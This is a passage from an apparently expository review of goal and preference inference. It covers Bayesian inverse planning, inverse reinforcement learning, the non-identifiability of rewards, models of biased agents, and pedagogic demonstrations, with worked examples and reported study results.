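- tea, then a scone
- coffee, milk, then a scone
- milk, coffee, then a scone

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues call each of these an intention. Their agent usually picks the intention with the best balance of reward and effort, using softmax choice, then carries it out efficiently. The observer works backwards with Bayes' rule, adding up the probabilities of all the intentions that could have produced the actions:

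P(actions | desire) = Σ P(actions | intention) × P(intention | desire)

The prior favours desires that take fewer words to express.

Suppose someone visits place A and then place C. Three desires would explain the trip: "A then C", "A and C", and "(A or B) then C". Assume all routes take the same effort, and each extra word makes a desire a third as probable to begin with. An agent who wants "A then C" has only one way to get it. An agent who wants "A and C" could equally have gone to C first, so the observed order had a probability of one half. The third desire also allows two routes and is two words longer.

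| Desire | After one trip | After the same trip on a second day |
|---|:-:|:-:|
| A then C | 64% | 78% |
| A and C | 32% | 20% |
| (A or B) then C | 4% | 2% |

The repeated trip is evidence that the order matters, because someone who didn't care about the order would sometimes have reversed it.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested the model on 33 people, who saw 19 pictures of an agent's route to one or more of three places. Eight pictures showed one trip, and 11 showed two trips on different days. For each picture, participants rated from 0 to 10 how sure they were that the agent had each of three desires. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92. When the agent made the same ordered trip twice, people became more confident that the order mattered, as in the table.

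A reduced version of the model checked only whether the actions satisfied the desire, ignoring the other ways the agent could have satisfied it. It treated "A then C" and "A and C" as equally good explanations no matter how often the agent repeated the trip, and its overall correlation was 0.80. The full model did better by a statistically significant margin, though the interval for the difference ran from just above zero to 0.18.

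This is good evidence that people can judge desires with logical and temporal structure, and that they consider what else the agent could have done. It is weaker evidence about how people represent those desires. The reduced model used the same three connecting words, so the comparison did not test structured desires against feature weights. An observer who used feature weights, with suitable features for combinations and orders, might have given the same ratings. Participants also rated only the three desires to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the experiment could not reveal a desire that people would infer but the model would not.

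### Goals written as programs

People also have goals that are awkward to express even with "and", "or" and "then". *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions a man named Gareth Wild who set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. Whether a space counted towards his goal depended on where he had parked on every previous visit.

Davidson and colleagues showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each person to invent a single-player game. They translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a programming language. Each program specifies what counts as playing the game and how to score it, so a computer can use it to score a record of someone's actions. For example, a program might award a point each time the player throws a ball from the rug into the bin.

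Davidson and colleagues counted 126 structures in the games, such as holding an object or an object landing somewhere. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. Such goals would be hard to capture with a fixed list of features, because each of those 63 structures would be missing from a list compiled without the one game that used it. These proportions depend partly on the programming language, which the researchers designed with these games in mind.

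They then built a generator that makes up new games by altering and recombining programs. One hundred people rated human and generated games on seven qualities, including how fun, creative and human-like they seemed, giving 892 sets of ratings. Generated games of the same general type as a human game received similar ratings to the human games on all seven. Generated games of types that no participant had invented seemed less human-like, harder to understand and less fun to play than the human games.

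The generator combines the two approaches that Ho and Griffiths contrast. It represents each goal as a structured program and estimates how human-like the program is from a weighted sum of 89 features, such as its size and whether any part is redundant.

Davidson and colleagues studied how people create goals. The games in their study show that an observer may have to recognise highly structured goals, but nobody in the study inferred a game's rules by watching someone play.

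### A robot that infers a program

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* addresses that harder problem. Its method, RIR, must infer a task from one to three demonstrations and then perform it in a new scene with different objects. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, proposes Python programs that might describe the task. A planner then estimates how sensible the demonstrator's actions would have been if each program were correct. The vision-language model uses these scores to revise its proposals, and the process repeats.

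Each program takes the objects in a scene as input and produces instructions in a small part of linear temporal logic. One program, for example, produces instructions to put all the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. If the demonstration used a spatula and a brush and the new scene has a ladle and a whisk, the program finds and sorts the new utensils without further training. Weights on the positions of the spatula and the brush would not transfer to the new scene, although weights on more general features might.

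RIR also has to infer how specific the task was. Suppose a demonstrator moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright throughout, though only 1 in 50 of the easy ways to move it there would keep it upright. The mug is then 50 times as likely to stay upright if that was part of the task as if it wasn't. The more specific explanation gains support because it rules out most of what the demonstrator could have done but didn't. The same reasoning favours "A then C" over "A and C".

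The engineers first tested RIR on 35 tasks in which an agent slides coloured shapes around a simulated table. Twenty-five were mainly about where things go. The other 10 added conditions, counting and the like, such as moving the circles to the top right if there is a triangle and moving the boxes there otherwise. The comparison method used the vision-language model without the planner's scores. These are the percentages of new scenes in which each method did what the demonstrator had intended:

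| Type of task | Demonstrations | RIR | Without the planner's scores |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Where things go | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Where things go | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

The tasks are hard for people too. Participants who watched the demonstrations and described the task in words made many mistakes. RIR identified more tasks from three demonstrations than participants did from one.

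The engineers then used RIR with a real robot arm on four long sorting and tidying tasks. It identified three of them correctly from a single demonstration. Its plans satisfied the demonstrator's intention in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the figure after three demonstrations was 10 per cent. These figures exclude physical failures such as dropped objects. The gap between 57 and 10 per cent is large, but four tasks are too few to show how well the method would work in general.

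RIR is a clear exception to the idea that engineers prefer weights. But the method it was compared with also wrote programs, so RIR's results show the value of checking whether a demonstration makes sense under each explanation, not that programs are better than features.

### Discrete goals and continuous bodies

An observer could also represent an agent's goal as discrete while picturing its movements in continuous detail, as in the GenEA model of Shah and colleagues. The goal is a final arrangement of blocks, and the agent has a short list of actions, such as picking up a block, putting it down temporarily and fixing it in place. To carry out these actions, the hands follow continuous, slightly imprecise paths, and objects fall under gravity. The model penalizes each plan for the kinetic energy it uses.

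Besides the experiment on goals and first actions, Shah and colleagues ran two others, with 60 people each, to test finer physical judgements. In one, participants saw 22 pairs of pictures of blocks before and after someone rearranged them, and judged whether that person had used one hand or two. GenEA's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.93. In the other, participants rated how difficult it would be for an agent to cross 22 rows of platforms, and the correlation was 0.91.

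In seven pairs of platform courses, the two courses differed only in whether some platforms were wood or stone. On average, people rated the wooden versions harder to cross, presumably because lighter platforms topple more easily. GenEA also rated the wooden versions harder, while a version of the model without gravity rated both the same.

This is strong evidence that observers consider continuous details such as weight and balance. It doesn't show that they represent desires as continuous weights, because Shah and colleagues told participants the final arrangement or gave them two to choose from. An experimenter could test whether they do by asking about something that is a matter of degree, such as how much an agent valued speed over safety.

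### Preferences that add up

Psychologists do use feature weights when they study matters of degree. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) applied a model that economists use to predict choices of cars and refrigerators to how children work out what others like. In this model, an option's value is the sum of its features' values, the agent chooses by a softmax rule, and the child infers the feature values by Bayes' rule. This is close to Bayesian IRL with a linear reward, except that there is no sequence of actions.

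In one of the experiments they modelled, 3- and 4-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. The children then chose a toy for the squirrel, and the experimenter repeated the procedure with other toys. When the box contained only the kind of toy the squirrel took, children gave him that kind an average of 0.96 times out of 2. The average was 1.29 when half the toys in the box were of that kind, and 1.67 when only 18 per cent were.

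The model explains the increase. A squirrel with no preference would take five red discs in a row about 3 per cent of the time from a box that was half red discs, but only about once in 5,000 attempts from the box where they were rare. Taking five red discs is therefore stronger evidence of a preference when red discs are rarer, and it is no evidence of one when the box contains nothing else.

Feature weights can also carry over to new objects. In another experiment, two-year-olds learned that one adult shared their taste in toys and another did not. They were more likely to rely on the first adult's taste when choosing between hidden toys than between hidden foods. Lucas and colleagues' model reproduces this pattern because toys share more features with each other than with food. Desires can therefore generalise without being structured, although the child still needs suitable features.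 Lucas and colleagues note that if someone chooses objects for a property the child doesn't notice, the child may attribute the choices to another property that happens to accompany it.

Adults' judgements fit the same kind of model. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices that other people had supposedly made. Of these students, 43 saw choices between bags of candy and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked candy X. The other 42 saw choices between sets of electric shocks and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for shock X. The model adds up the values of everything in an option, assumes softmax choice and applies Bayes' rule.

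Jern and colleagues illustrate the inference with candies that are each worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with a 40 per cent chance of being worth 2. These are the probabilities that candy X is worth 2 after each choice:

| Observed choice | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|:-:|
| X with A, instead of X with B | 40% |
| X with A, instead of B | 45% |
| X, instead of A | 51% |
| X, instead of A or B | 56% |

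The first choice is uninformative because the person would have received X either way. In the second, the person may have wanted A, or simply more candy. Turning down two other candies for X alone is the strongest evidence in the table.

The model's ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candy and 0.90 for shocks, without any parameters fitted to their answers. The result for shocks is less convincing than it looks, because a rule that used a single property of the choice, such as the number of options turned down, fitted better than the model for 21 of the 39 students whose answers Jern and colleagues analysed individually. But the rules had an advantage, because the property varied from student to student and Jern and colleagues picked the best one for each student after seeing their answers.

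People can apparently infer how much an agent cares about several things at once in richer settings too. In the study with the blob monster, participants judged how much it cared about trees, red ground and their own robot.

Adding the candies' values was a sensible default in this experiment because nothing suggested that two candies might be better or worse together than apart, so the results don't show that people think all desires add up. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that values don't always combine this way. A Blu-ray disc is worth little without a player, chips go better with salsa, and ice cream is worse with tomatoes. If A and B are worth much more together than apart, choosing a bag of X, A and B is weaker evidence of liking X. Jern and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Leon Bergen and colleagues, which found that people consider some of these interactions, and note that their own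 method could use a different rule for combining values.

People may therefore add up the values of unrelated goods but look for combinations when goods are related. An experiment could test this by showing observers someone who takes coffee with sugar but refuses either one alone, then asking what that person would do with tea and honey. The studies of structured desires described above did not test a competing model with feature weights, and Jern and colleagues did not test one with logical structure.

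### Believing everything at once

Jara-Ettinger makes a related objection to how models represent beliefs. A belief in a POMDP assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. If 20 facts about a room could each be true or false, the room has more than a million possible states, and the observer has to consider what probability the agent gives to each one.

People don't seem to do this. In his example, Sally takes a sip from a coffee cup and spits it out, and an observer concludes that she didn't know the cup contained leftover wine. The observer doesn't need to consider whether Sally knows that she is standing up or knows the speed of sound. A POMDP can't leave such beliefs out, because it can evaluate only complete descriptions of what she believes.

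Treating the 20 facts as independent would reduce a million probabilities to 20. But the observer would still need to list every fact, and could no longer represent connected beliefs, such as the belief that a food truck must be in one of two parking spots. The two fields represent beliefs in largely the same way. Baker and colleagues' Bayesian theory of mind gives the hungry student simple, discrete desires, but represents his beliefs with the same kind of model, a POMDP, that engineers developed for robots with unreliable sensors.

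Jara-Ettinger suggests that an observer might start by assuming that other people see the immediate situation much as the observer does, then note only the differences that matter. The description of Sally's mind would then have one entry, about the wine. This would save much work, but the observer would misjudge anyone whose beliefs differed in a way the observer had not considered.

Young children may start with a similar assumption about desires. In a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, toddlers saw an adult enjoy raw broccoli and show disgust at the crackers that most of the toddlers preferred. When the adult held out her hand and asked for some food, about 13 per cent of 14-month-olds gave her broccoli, compared with 69 per cent of 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues simulated a learner that compares two hypotheses, that everyone has the same tastes and that each person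 has their own. When families have broadly similar tastes, the first, simpler hypothesis explains a few choices well. As the learner sees more choices, small but consistent differences between people make the second hypothesis more probable.

The simulation matched the toddlers better when the learner began 90 per cent sure that everyone has the same tastes. An observer who assumed shared beliefs, as Jara-Ettinger suggests, would need a comparable rule for how much odd behaviour it takes before they represent Sally's beliefs separately.

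## Many explanations for one action

Suppose an observer has watched someone cross the nine-square room a million times, starting from every square. The observer knows this person's policy almost exactly and can predict each step about as well as anyone could, but may still not know what the person wants, because many reward functions produce the same policy. Reward functions are usually not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited behaviour wouldn't single out the right one.

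Some of this ambiguity is harmless because the rival rewards lead to the same choices in every environment, but some of it causes bad predictions when the environment changes, such as when a wall moves. Engineers and ordinary people handle the ambiguity differently, partly because ordinary people usually have far fewer observations to work from.

### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Someone who values an evening at the café at 3 and an evening at home at 1 behaves exactly like someone who values them at 103 and 101. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that adding a constant to every reward never changes the policy of an agent that acts forever. The rule can fail when the agent can end the task. In the nine-square room, each move has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. Adding 2 would raise that reward to +1, so the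 agent would keep moving and never enter the goal square.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious ambiguity in 1999, called potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and gives back the potential of each state it leaves. Suppose the middle square of the room has a potential of 5, every other square has 0, and there is no discounting. Entering the middle square is now worth 4 instead of −1, and leaving it is worth −6. The route up, left, up to the door gives 4 − 6 − 1 = −3. The route left, up, up avoids the middle and also gives −3. Both routes were worth −3 before the potential was added. An observer can't tell whether this person enjoys entering the middle square exactly as much as they dislike leaving it, or doesn't care about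 it at all. Confusing the two does no harm, because shaping a reward in this way leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

Under softmax choice, an observer also can't separate how much an agent cares from how reliably it chooses, because the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by Q. A careful person who loses 1 per move, with β at 1, therefore acts the same as a careless person who loses 5 per move, with β at 0.2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that assuming the wrong β is therefore fairly safe, since it rescales the inferred reward without changing how it ranks policies.

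Cao and colleagues worked out everything that remains ambiguous when the reward depends on the state and the action. They used the version of softmax choice found in maximum causal entropy IRL. The rewards that produce a given policy π are exactly those of this form:

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The observer can choose v freely, one number for each state. With nine squares and four actions in each, the reward consists of 36 numbers, but the policy has only 27 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. That leaves nine numbers undetermined, one per square. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, so the ambiguity isn't specific to grids.

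The simplest choice is to set every v to zero. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability, divided by β. With β at 1, the person at the start who wants the door would get about −0.8 for going up, −0.8 for going left and −2.8 for going right. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits the data perfectly. It describes someone who goes up out of habit, because they like going up. If a barrier is put above the start, an agent with this reward will keep walking into it nearly half the time, while a person who wants the door will go round it.

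### What a change of surroundings can settle

An observer who sees the person go round the barrier can rule out the habit reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for two experts. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if a matrix built from the effects of actions in the two environments has a rank of one less than twice the number of states. For the nine-square room, the required rank is 17.

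These proofs require the reward to stay the same while the surroundings change. That assumption is reasonable for one person on two days, but much less certain for two people, because the observer doesn't know what each of them wants.

Restricting what a reward can depend on helps too. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if a reward depends only on the state, how actions move the agent determines whether the reward can be identified up to a constant. For example, if the nine squares are coloured like a chessboard, an agent that has to move at every step alternates between dark and light squares whatever it does, so its behaviour can't reveal a general liking for dark squares. If it can also stand still, it will linger on dark squares when it likes them.

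Economists often fix one reward in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy reveals only differences between actions, so the baseline has to be set by convention. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that giving up on a story is worth 0 so that they could work out what reading each chapter was worth. If such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly but may make wrong predictions about a new pricing scheme. Economists have worked out that some predictions hold for every reward that fits the data, and which ones these are.

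An agent may also still be finding out what it likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best but is not guaranteed to learn how much better it is, because a viewer who settles on thrillers looks much the same whether comedies are nearly as good or unbearable. If the observer instead knows that the viewer makes softmax choices based on steadily improving estimates, it can infer the size of the difference from how often the viewer mistakenly picks the worse option. With β at 1, choosing thrillers 88 per cent of the time and comedies 12 per cent implies that thrillers are worth 2 more.

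The observer also needs to know how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a shaped reward gives the middle square a potential of 1,000. Entering the square gives a reward of 900, and leaving it one step later gives −1,000, which is worth −900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. A planner that uses 0.91 instead values the later penalty at −910 and expects a net loss of 10, which is more than it would lose on any direct route across the room. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned with one discount factor can be as wrong as their measure allows when used with another, however close the two are. The same applies to small changes in the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that very mild errors in the assumed model of choice can lead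 to very large errors in the reward.

These are worst cases. An observer who favoured small rewards would probably not choose a potential of 1,000, although Skalse and Abate say that including such preferences leaves their analysis largely unchanged.

### A rational agent and its opposite

All the positive results above assume that the observer knows how the agent plans, apart from a detail or two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, together with the reward function that the person actually has. Someone who always walks straight to the door could be any of these:

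| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the best actions | Reaching the door is good |
| Picks the worst actions | Reaching the door is bad |
| Takes whatever pays most right now | Each step this person takes is worth 1, and every other step 0 |
| Ignores the reward and follows this policy | Nothing matters |

The perfectly irrational person in the second row behaves like the rational one in the first in every possible environment, so moving the walls can't help an observer tell them apart. An assistant who picked the wrong row would try either to keep someone away from a door they want to reach or to bring them to one they want to avoid.

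Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Replacing "largest" with "smallest" and reversing the sign of the reward turns the first row into the second. An equally short change turns it back, so neither row can be much simpler than the other. The last two rows are close to the simplest possible, because their programs contain little beyond the policy itself, which any explanation has to reproduce.

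They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the rest. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on it, but does assume a sensible programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest program.

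By Bayes' rule, if two explanations give every action the same probability, observing actions doesn't change the odds between them. An observer who starts out a million to one against perverse planners will stay there. Inverse planning makes an assumption of this kind by never allowing β to be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that they can't be derived from behaviour alone. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

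### Learning how an agent plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer an agent's rewards with weak assumptions. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that its planning is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its rewards on some of the tasks. A neural network learned to imitate the agent's planning, and their program worked backwards through the network to find the rewards.

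They tested this on simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to temptation. These are the results for an agent that didn't foresee its own temptations. The middle column gives the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum possible.

| How the observer models the agent's planning | Share of possible reward | Agent's actions predicted in new grids |
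|---|:-:|:-:|
| Assumes perfect planning | 86% | 60% |
| Assumes softmax choice | 74% | 59% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 91% | 59% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, starting from perfect planning | 88% | 62% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, without that starting point | 3% | 71% |

The last row is the result we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When nothing tied the program's model of planning to good planning, it predicted actions better than any other version but recovered almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

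Learning the planner gave 86 to 90 per cent of the possible reward on average across all 12 kinds of agent, compared with 80 per cent for assuming softmax choice and 67 per cent for assuming perfect planning. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that inferring goals requires a full theory of human bias. But the networks planned imprecisely. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward and the networks about 87 per cent, so Shah and colleagues concluded that the imprecision reduced performance more than learning improved it. Each experiment also used 8,000 demonstrations, none from humans.

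### Judging from one path

Engineers can often collect more data, such as the 110 million trips behind the Google Maps model, but this only makes their estimate of the policy more precise. To resolve the ambiguities above, they need observations from a different environment, a reward known in advance, or a tie-breaking rule, such as Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins or the maximum entropy principle.

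Someone watching a stranger in the street sees only one path. Jara-Ettinger argues that actions alone can't reveal how many rewards and costs are involved, so the observer must already know what people generally want, what usually matters in this kind of situation, and what this particular person is like. Suppose a man leaves his office at noon and walks towards a sandwich shop and a tattoo parlour that stand side by side. His path fits both goals equally well. Most observers would guess that he wants a sandwich, but a colleague who has heard him talk for weeks about getting a tattoo might not.

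Strong priors let people judge quickly, but also lead them to misjudge unusual people. Nor do they explain how people come up with possible explanations. In Jara-Ettinger's example, a friend doesn't turn up for coffee. You suspect that she got distracted, lost track of time or mixed up the date. Any of these would explain her absence, yet you keep thinking and remember that the café has a second branch next to her office, so she may have gone there, which you hadn't considered at first.

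### Guessing a word from a few blocks

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* tests an account of how such ideas arise. In its task, Block Words, observers watch an agent stack lettered blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and they guess the word as the tower grows. The blocks in each round could spell about 150 to 800 words, far more than anyone would consider one by one.

The model keeps only a handful of guesses. After each move, it does the following:

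1. It proposes new words by completing a partial word already on the table, with common words more likely to come up.
2. For each word, it works out how an agent spelling that word would plan, and how probable the moves so far would be.
3. It weighs each new guess by that probability and by how common the word is, then divides by how readily the word came up. Otherwise a word would gain credit just for being easy to think of.
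4. It updates the weights of its older guesses and keeps a few words at random, favouring those with high weights.

Suppose the agent has built "ink" and a block with P is free. The goal could be to spell "pink". Then the agent puts T on top of the P. The letters can still spell "pink", but someone who wanted to spell it would probably not cover the block they needed next, so the model no longer infers that goal.

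One hundred people each watched eight of 16 rounds and typed as many guesses as they liked. The researchers measured how much the spread of people's guesses overlapped with each model's, with 1 meaning identical. The combined model scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept. A model that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that only completed partial words, without checking them against the agent's plan, scored 0.30 to 0.32. Guesses from two halves of the human group overlapped at 0.44.

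The differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the models to the same human data. They also excluded 175 of the 800 responses, mostly from people who added guesses but never removed one, although the instructions required it. Those people may have misunderstood, but their responses were also the least like those of a model that discards bad guesses.

The rounds in which the obvious completions made no sense are more convincing. People did considerably better in these rounds than the model that only completed words, so they must have been considering what a sensible agent would do. In other rounds, the first few moves suggested the wrong word. People stuck with "atom" and "custom" after the evidence favored other words, and so did the combined model when it kept only two guesses. The model that evaluated every word did not make this mistake. A mistake that people share with a model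 is good evidence that they share some of its method, because different methods are less likely to produce the same mistake than the same right answer.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Softmax choice treats mistakes as independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more likely. But many human errors are systematic. A commuter turns towards the old office out of habit, a chess player looks only two moves ahead, and a student who expects a paper to take two weeks starts it a month early and still misses the deadline.

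Suppose an agent walks four steps into a dead end, and each step is worth 2 less than the alternative. With β at 1, softmax choice gives each step a probability of 0.12, and all four together about 1 in 5,000. If the observer allows a 10 per cent chance that the agent planned badly and thought the passage led through, one error can explain all four steps, and their probability rises to about 6 per cent. An observer who could explain the steps only as separate slips would have to conclude that the agent wanted something in the dead end.

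Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed a suitable agent in 2020. It does a limited amount of planning at each step, acts on the result, and then plans some more. The Block Words model uses a later version of this agent. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary and colleagues, 2021) adds agents that confuse their goal with a similar one or perform an action they didn't intend. Compared with the alternatives tested, this model better explained people's judgements about agents stacking blocks or solving a puzzle with locked doors. This suggests that people don't assume others plan perfectly and err only in carrying out their plans.

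Other errors come from how people value time. Most people choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, but some of the same people take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal by dividing a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days. With k at 0.2, the $110 is worth more than the $100 when both are a month away (15.3 against 14.3), but less when the $100 is available now (91.7 against 100).

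In Shah and colleagues' grids, an agent that discounts in this way and doesn't foresee the reversal sets out for a large reward but stops at a small one on the way. An agent that foresees the reversal takes a longer and riskier route to avoid the small reward. An observer who assumes softmax choice will think the first agent prefers the small reward and the second is clumsy, although both set out wanting the large one.

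In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built a model of an observer that considers such explanations. It uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's preferences and biases together, allowing for both false beliefs and temptation. People shown the same choices also explained them by systematic departures from the best course of action, which suggests that ordinary observers know about temptation and allow for it.

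How much the omissions matter depends on what the observer needs. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes softmax choice will still find the agent's best policy if, in every state, the agent's most probable action is its best one. This condition can hold for someone who slips at random, but not for someone who gives in every time they pass the bakery. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, random errors reduced the observer's reward more than bias did. An observer who assumed perfect planning got 83 to 88 per cent of the possible reward when learning from biased agents that made no random errors, but only 9 per cent when learning from an unbiased agent that made them. This result is partly due to the task, in which finding the single best square was nearly enough.

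Adding biases one at a time is difficult because, as Ho and Griffiths note, decades of research have produced a long list of errors people make in particular situations but little guidance on which will dominate in a new one. They favour resource rationality, the idea that people make the best decisions they can when the effort of thinking is taken into account, which could replace the list with a single principle. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this approach will identify what people want, because it would be very hard to apply and would assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

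### Modelling observers or measuring desires

Jara-Ettinger suggests that human theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people choose. Scientific theories also benefit from leaving things out. If he is right, a model of how people infer goals should be simpler than a model of how they choose, and IRL may be too detailed.

A result from Block Words fits this suggestion. When the researchers gave the imagined agent a cleverer search method, the model matched people slightly less well. They take this to mean that people may not picture the details of how someone else searches for a plan.

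If we try to learn what people want by copying how people judge each other, we may also copy their mistakes. Suppose most observers who see a dieter eat cake conclude that she loves cake. The model that best matches their judgements will also infer that she loves cake, even if she would pay to have it taken away. A correlation of 0.97 with human judgements is therefore no evidence that the judgements are right. The maze experiments couldn't provide such evidence, because the aliens had no desires beyond those the experimenters gave them.

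Each round of Block Words had a correct answer, so the game gives a small example of the gap between matching people's judgements and identifying the correct word. The version of the model that kept two guesses matched people best and gave the correct word an average probability of 15 per cent. The version that kept ten matched people slightly less well but gave the correct word 18 per cent. Shah and colleagues' table shows a larger, related gap between predicting what an agent does and recovering what it wants.

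A proper test would need two sets of people, agents and observers. The agents would first reveal their preferences independently, for example by ranking foods in private and receiving one of their top choices. They would then make other choices on camera, some in a hurry, out of habit or in the presence of temptation. The observers would watch and judge what each agent wanted. Researchers could fit several models to the observers' judgements, then score both the models and the observers against the private rankings and the agents' choices in new surroundings.

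The worry would be misplaced if the model that best matched observers' judgements also came closest to the rankings. The two aims would conflict if adding habits and temptation to a model improved its match to the rankings but worsened its match to the judgements. If Jara-Ettinger's suggestion is right, the observers' simple theory should do best when there is little evidence. A detailed model can explain a single path in too many ways, but it should do better than the simple one after hundreds of paths. If the simple theory did worse even on a single path, people's success would have to come from something else, such as their knowledge of what others usually want.

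The weak point of this design is that treating the private rankings as true preferences is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning each agent a goal and paying the agent to pursue it, as long as the agent cares about the money. But an agent with only an assigned goal has no temptations, so the researchers would have to add one and decide for themselves whether giving in to it counted as a mistake.

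## Demonstrations meant to teach

Standard IRL assumes that the agent performs a task as if nobody were watching. But people often know they are being watched and act in ways that help the observer understand them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook teaching a beginner to cook a chicken. After touching the raw meat, the cook might make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands, to signal that the meat must not contaminate other food.

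A cook like this is a demonstrator, an agent who acts so that others can learn from them. Many reward functions can explain an ordinary action, but a demonstrator can choose an action that fewer of them explain.

### A detour across an orange square

Suppose the right-hand square in the middle row of the nine-square room is orange, and an observer doesn't know whether it is safe or carries a 2-point penalty for entering. An agent at the start wants to reach the door. The direct route takes three moves and avoids the orange square, while the shortest route across it takes five. The agent loses 1 point per move, so the longer route loses 2 more points than the direct one if orange is safe and 4 more if it is dangerous. For simplicity, assume that these are the only two routes and that the agent chooses between them by softmax with β = 1.

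An agent who is only doing the task takes the detour 12 per cent of the time if orange is safe and 2 per cent if it is dangerous. A literal observer, who assumes that the agent is only doing the task, applies Bayes' rule as usual:

P_literal(R | path) ∝ P_doing(path | R) × P(R)

A demonstrator works out this inference in advance and favours paths that would lead the literal observer to the true reward function:

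P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_literal(R | path)^α

The parameter α measures how strongly the demonstrator favours informative paths. A pragmatic observer knows that the demonstrator is choosing in this way, and applies Bayes' rule again:

P_pragmatic(R | path) ∝ P_showing(path | R) × P(R)

With α at 2 and even odds to begin with, the results are:

| | Detour taken if orange is safe | Detour taken if orange is dangerous | Probability of "safe" after the detour | Probability of "safe" after the direct route |
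|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Doing, with a literal observer | 12% | 2% | 87% | 47% |
| Showing, with a pragmatic observer | 77% | 6% | 93% | 20% |

The literal observer learns almost nothing from the direct route. The pragmatic observer takes it as a warning, because a demonstrator would probably have crossed the orange square if it were safe. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, compare such inferences to everyday language. If a friend says "I ate some of the pizza", you conclude that some is left, because a friend who had finished it would have said so.

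The formula for showing does not directly account for the penalties a demonstrator incurs along a path. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a later version in which the demonstrator receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus proportional to the increase in the probability the literal observer assigns to the true reward function.

### Showing and doing

Ho and colleagues tested in 2016 whether people demonstrate in this way. In the main experiment, 58 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles. The yellow goal was worth 10 points and white tiles 0. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants earned 2 cents per point.

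After some practice, everyone learned which colours were safe. One group earned points for their own moves. The other group did too, but knew that another person would watch their moves and use the lessons on a different grid. That person's points would be added to the demonstrator's bonus.

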